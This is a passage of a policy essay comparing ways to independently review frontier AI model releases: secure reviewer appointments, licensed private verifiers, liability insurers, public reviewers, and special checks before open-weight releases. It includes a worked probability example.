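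Drafts should also go on the record, with a reason for each important change. The SEC's 2020 panel wanted rating agencies to do something similar when a rating differed significantly from their preliminary calculations.

### Secure appointments and outside work

If legislators let developers choose their reviewers, they can at least make it hard to punish a strict one. A law could require a non-renewable term of, say, three years, and let the developer dismiss the reviewer early only if a regulator agreed there was good cause. A reviewer who wrote a harsh report in the first year would then lose no income from that client.

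A reviewer with a secure appointment might still lose other clients after an unfavorable review. There are only a handful of large developers, they talk to one another, and a reviewer whose appointment is about to end needs a new one. Gujarat's original three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop its auditors from hiding most violations. Rotation doesn't help much when the next client also wants leniency. Secure appointments also protect incompetent reviewers, so the regulator would need the power to remove them.

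Limits on reviewers' other work address a different temptation, which is to go easy on a client that also buys their advice. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. A ban on selling advice to a client under review would be simple to write, but it would cost specialists income, because the firms that know most about securing AI models earn money by helping developers secure them.

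Brundage and colleagues combine several such rules. Reviewers would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for favourable ones. People moving between AI companies and reviewers would have to observe a cooling-off period. Reviewers could change the scope of a review when they found something unexpected, and developers would have a structured process for correcting factual errors without influencing the conclusions. These rules are sensible, but most limit the effects of client payment without ending it. Brundage and colleagues seem to agree, since they call for urgent work on other ways to pay reviewers.

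Reviewers' shares in AI companies need a separate rule. Review organizations often recruit from these companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares straight away. A reviewer who is strict with a past employer could therefore lose a good deal of personal wealth. A cooling-off period lasting until the shares are sold would remove this conflict, but it could keep some of the best-qualified people out for years.

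### Competition under licence

Supporters of private verification reasonably object that the government may not know enough to regulate reviewers well. An argument for the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026) includes the concession that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies building the models. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and a co-author at Anthropic propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and require developers to buy oversight from licensed private bodies, which it would hold to those outcomes.

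*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care and would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Ball's case for speed is strong. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and definitions written around one way of building AI failed to cover the reasoning models that came next. A private body could revise a test in days, while an agency might need a year to revise a rule. It could also oversee the whole company instead of one model that will soon be out of date. With several private bodies, regulators could compare their methods instead of relying on one untested approach. A private body could also pass safety findings between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared them directly.

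These are real advantages over a slow public regulator, and licensing would exclude the least competent reviewers. But the benefits of competition depend on who chooses the reviewer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that a government would need expertise to detect which verifiers grade too easily, and that its lack of that same expertise was the justification for using private verifiers.

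Weil's objection is somewhat overstated. Rerunning a sample of tests, or noticing that one verifier misses planted flaws that others find, takes less expertise than designing a whole system of tests. The objection is much stronger for judgements about acceptable risk, which an agency can't rerun. Legislators could also keep competition but remove the developer's choice of reviewer, by having licensed bodies compete for assignments from a board. Most of Ball's arguments about speed and experiment would still hold, but the argument for a voluntary scheme would not, because developers are less likely to volunteer for a reviewer they can't choose.

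### Can insurers do the job?

Weil's own proposal is to require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurer act as verifier. The insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk, and loses the client if it overestimates the risk. It can hire the same experts as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the testing, in which case the firm works for a company that loses money if the test is wrong. The insurer can also require developers to fix problems to stay insured.

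One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks this works because the buyers of a faulty appliance are usually the people it would hurt, so they want a strict tester. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never bought the product. The Institute for Law and AI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from fire precautions that individual householders neglect. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

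Cyber insurance, a more recent precedent, is discouraging. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify that clients had the protections they claimed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers of AI users have the same difficulty, since they often can't see which models a client runs or how it controls them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. The forum post *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* argues that frontier developers are poor customers because they are large enough to do without insurance and know the risks much better than an insurer does. A legal mandate would make developers buy insurance, but insurers would still know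 less than they do about the risks.

Insurers can probably learn to price common losses, such as an agent that damages a customer's data. They have less reason to price rare catastrophes fully, because an insurer can't pay more than it has. If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion would have an expected loss of only $10 million a year, so a premium based on that loss would reflect 1 percent of the risk.

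Experience would be unlikely to correct a bad estimate either. An insurer that wrongly put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would still have a 99 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years, and its low premiums would attract clients in the meantime. A developer that collects three honest quotes and takes the cheapest in effect chooses the most optimistic view of its own safety, just as an issuer might publish the best of three ratings.

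Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect such extreme risks, and that on these an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of whatever the premium doesn't cover. Several schemes would put more money behind the promise to pay:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage companies to monitor one another and share safety technology.
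- The government could act as insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, priced according to risk.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years and lose the investors' money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of such cover.

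All three still require a credible estimate of the risk from an independent reviewer, so they can't replace one. Weil's best remaining argument is that precautions against ordinary losses, such as guarding the model against theft and closely monitoring what agents do, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for a model on the developer's own computers, but much less so for open weights, which nobody needs to steal and whose use the developer can't monitor.

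### Review by a public body

A tax-funded public reviewer has no client to lose, and a law can give it the right to demand a model and its records. This removes more of the ways a developer can influence its reviewer than any private arrangement does. The usual objection is that a public body might not do the job well.

The record of public regulators gives some reason to doubt that a public body would review AI releases well. GAO found that the SEC probably lacked the staff to examine the three largest rating agencies every two years and the others every three, as it had planned. Health officials registered a fake ethics board, and the FDA, a far stronger regulator, approved Ketek partly on fraudulent research. Experts whom a public body hires from AI companies may hope to return to them, and staff who deal with the same few companies every week may come to share their views. Ministers could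 also pressure the body to help a national champion or hurt a company they dislike.

Open-weight releases by the largest developers might be few enough for a public body to staff their review. If there were ten a year and each review took eight specialists one month, the work would occupy about seven people full time, plus managers and support staff. Their salaries would be high for a government but small compared with the cost of training one such model. A public body would have more trouble reviewing every weekly update to every hosted model, so the case for private reviewers is stronger for those updates.

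### An open-weight release under two systems

Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of a model that knows a great deal of biology. Filters block dangerous requests on the company's own servers. Without the filters, the model would substantially help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody has established this yet. Suppose also that any honest panel of experts has a 10 percent chance of missing this danger.

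Under the first system, the developer picks the panel by talking informally to three groups and hiring the one that seems least worried. If the groups' errors are independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly approve the model is 27 percent. The contract covers the model with its normal safeguards, and the panel truthfully reports that the model refuses dangerous requests. One member asks to test a version without the safeguards, but the launch is ten days away and the developer says there is no time. The developer publishes the weights and a summary of the report on the same morning.

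When a developer chooses its own reviewers, outsiders can't tell from the summary it publishes whether it took the review seriously. A company that cares about safety can choose the best experts in the world, give them more access than any law requires, and act on what they find. Its panel could well be better than one drawn from a list. But a company that cares less could publish much the same summary without lying.

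Under the second system, the developer must give notice 60 days before release. An assigning body draws a panel of three experts from a list and pays them a fixed fee from a levy. It also sets the scope of the review, which includes removing the model's safeguards and retraining it on biological data, as a malicious user might. A second team reruns a random fifth of the tests. The panel sends its verdict to the developer and the government at the same time, and the weights stay private until the second team has finished.

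The developer gets only one try, so the risk that the panel wrongly approves the model is back to 10 percent. The government could reduce it further by requiring a second full panel to agree. That would cut the risk to 1 percent if the panels' errors were independent, or to 5.5 percent if the panels were certain to agree in half of all cases and erred independently in the rest. But if each panel also wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, requiring both to approve would raise wrongful refusals from 10 percent to 19 percent in the first case and 14.5 percent in the second.

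The second system's most likely point of failure is its list of experts. If only 20 people in the country could judge this question, and 12 of them had worked for an AI developer or owned shares in one, a random draw of three would include at least two of those 12 about 66 percent of the time. Excluding all 12 would leave eight people, and this one review would occupy five of them if the second team had two members. The eight would soon be checking one another's work all year, which would discourage harsh criticism.

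Ties to a rival are also a problem. An expert with shares in a company that sells access to a closed model might gain if the panel blocked a free competitor. Randomly drawn reviewers could therefore be biased for or against release.

The assigning body could widen the list of reviewers by recruiting virologists and security engineers who have never worked in AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting when no single organisation has all the expertise. A panel might then have one member who knows the developers' methods well and two who have no ties to the industry, with all three disclosing their interests publicly. This would help with conflicts of interest, but not with a mistake that the whole field shares. If nobody yet knows how much laboratory skill an amateur needs, every panel may misjudge this for the same reason.

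### When nobody can take the model back

Many remedies for lenient review correct mistakes only after approval. Suppose a back-check finds a serious mistake 30 days after a model is approved. If the developer hosts the model, the developer can withdraw it, but the public has already faced 30 days of extra risk. If the weights have been released, the risk continues for as long as anybody keeps a copy, even if the regulator revokes the reviewer's licence and the insurer cancels the policy.

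The threat of such penalties might still make a reviewer more careful beforehand, but open release weakens that threat too, because it makes failures harder to discover. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them. If someone runs a private copy to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model helped or which panel approved it, in which case the reviewer would keep its clean record.

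Checks on an open release therefore need to finish before the release. Weil would have insurers reassess a developer that moves to open weights, but this is useful only if the developer has to wait for the result. A waiting period would also leave time for back-checks and for objections from earlier reviewers. In the meantime, the developer could offer the model through its own servers, which would give customers most of the benefits and let the company learn how people try to misuse it. This trial would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the panel would still have to test that itself.

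Wrongly delaying a release does less lasting damage than wrongly allowing one, because the developer can still publish the model later. But researchers and small companies lose the use of the model while they wait, and Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, while warning that this could change. Refusing a release protects almost nobody if equally capable weights are already available from someone else. The panel should compare the model with what people can already download, and repeat the comparison if the release slips by several months.
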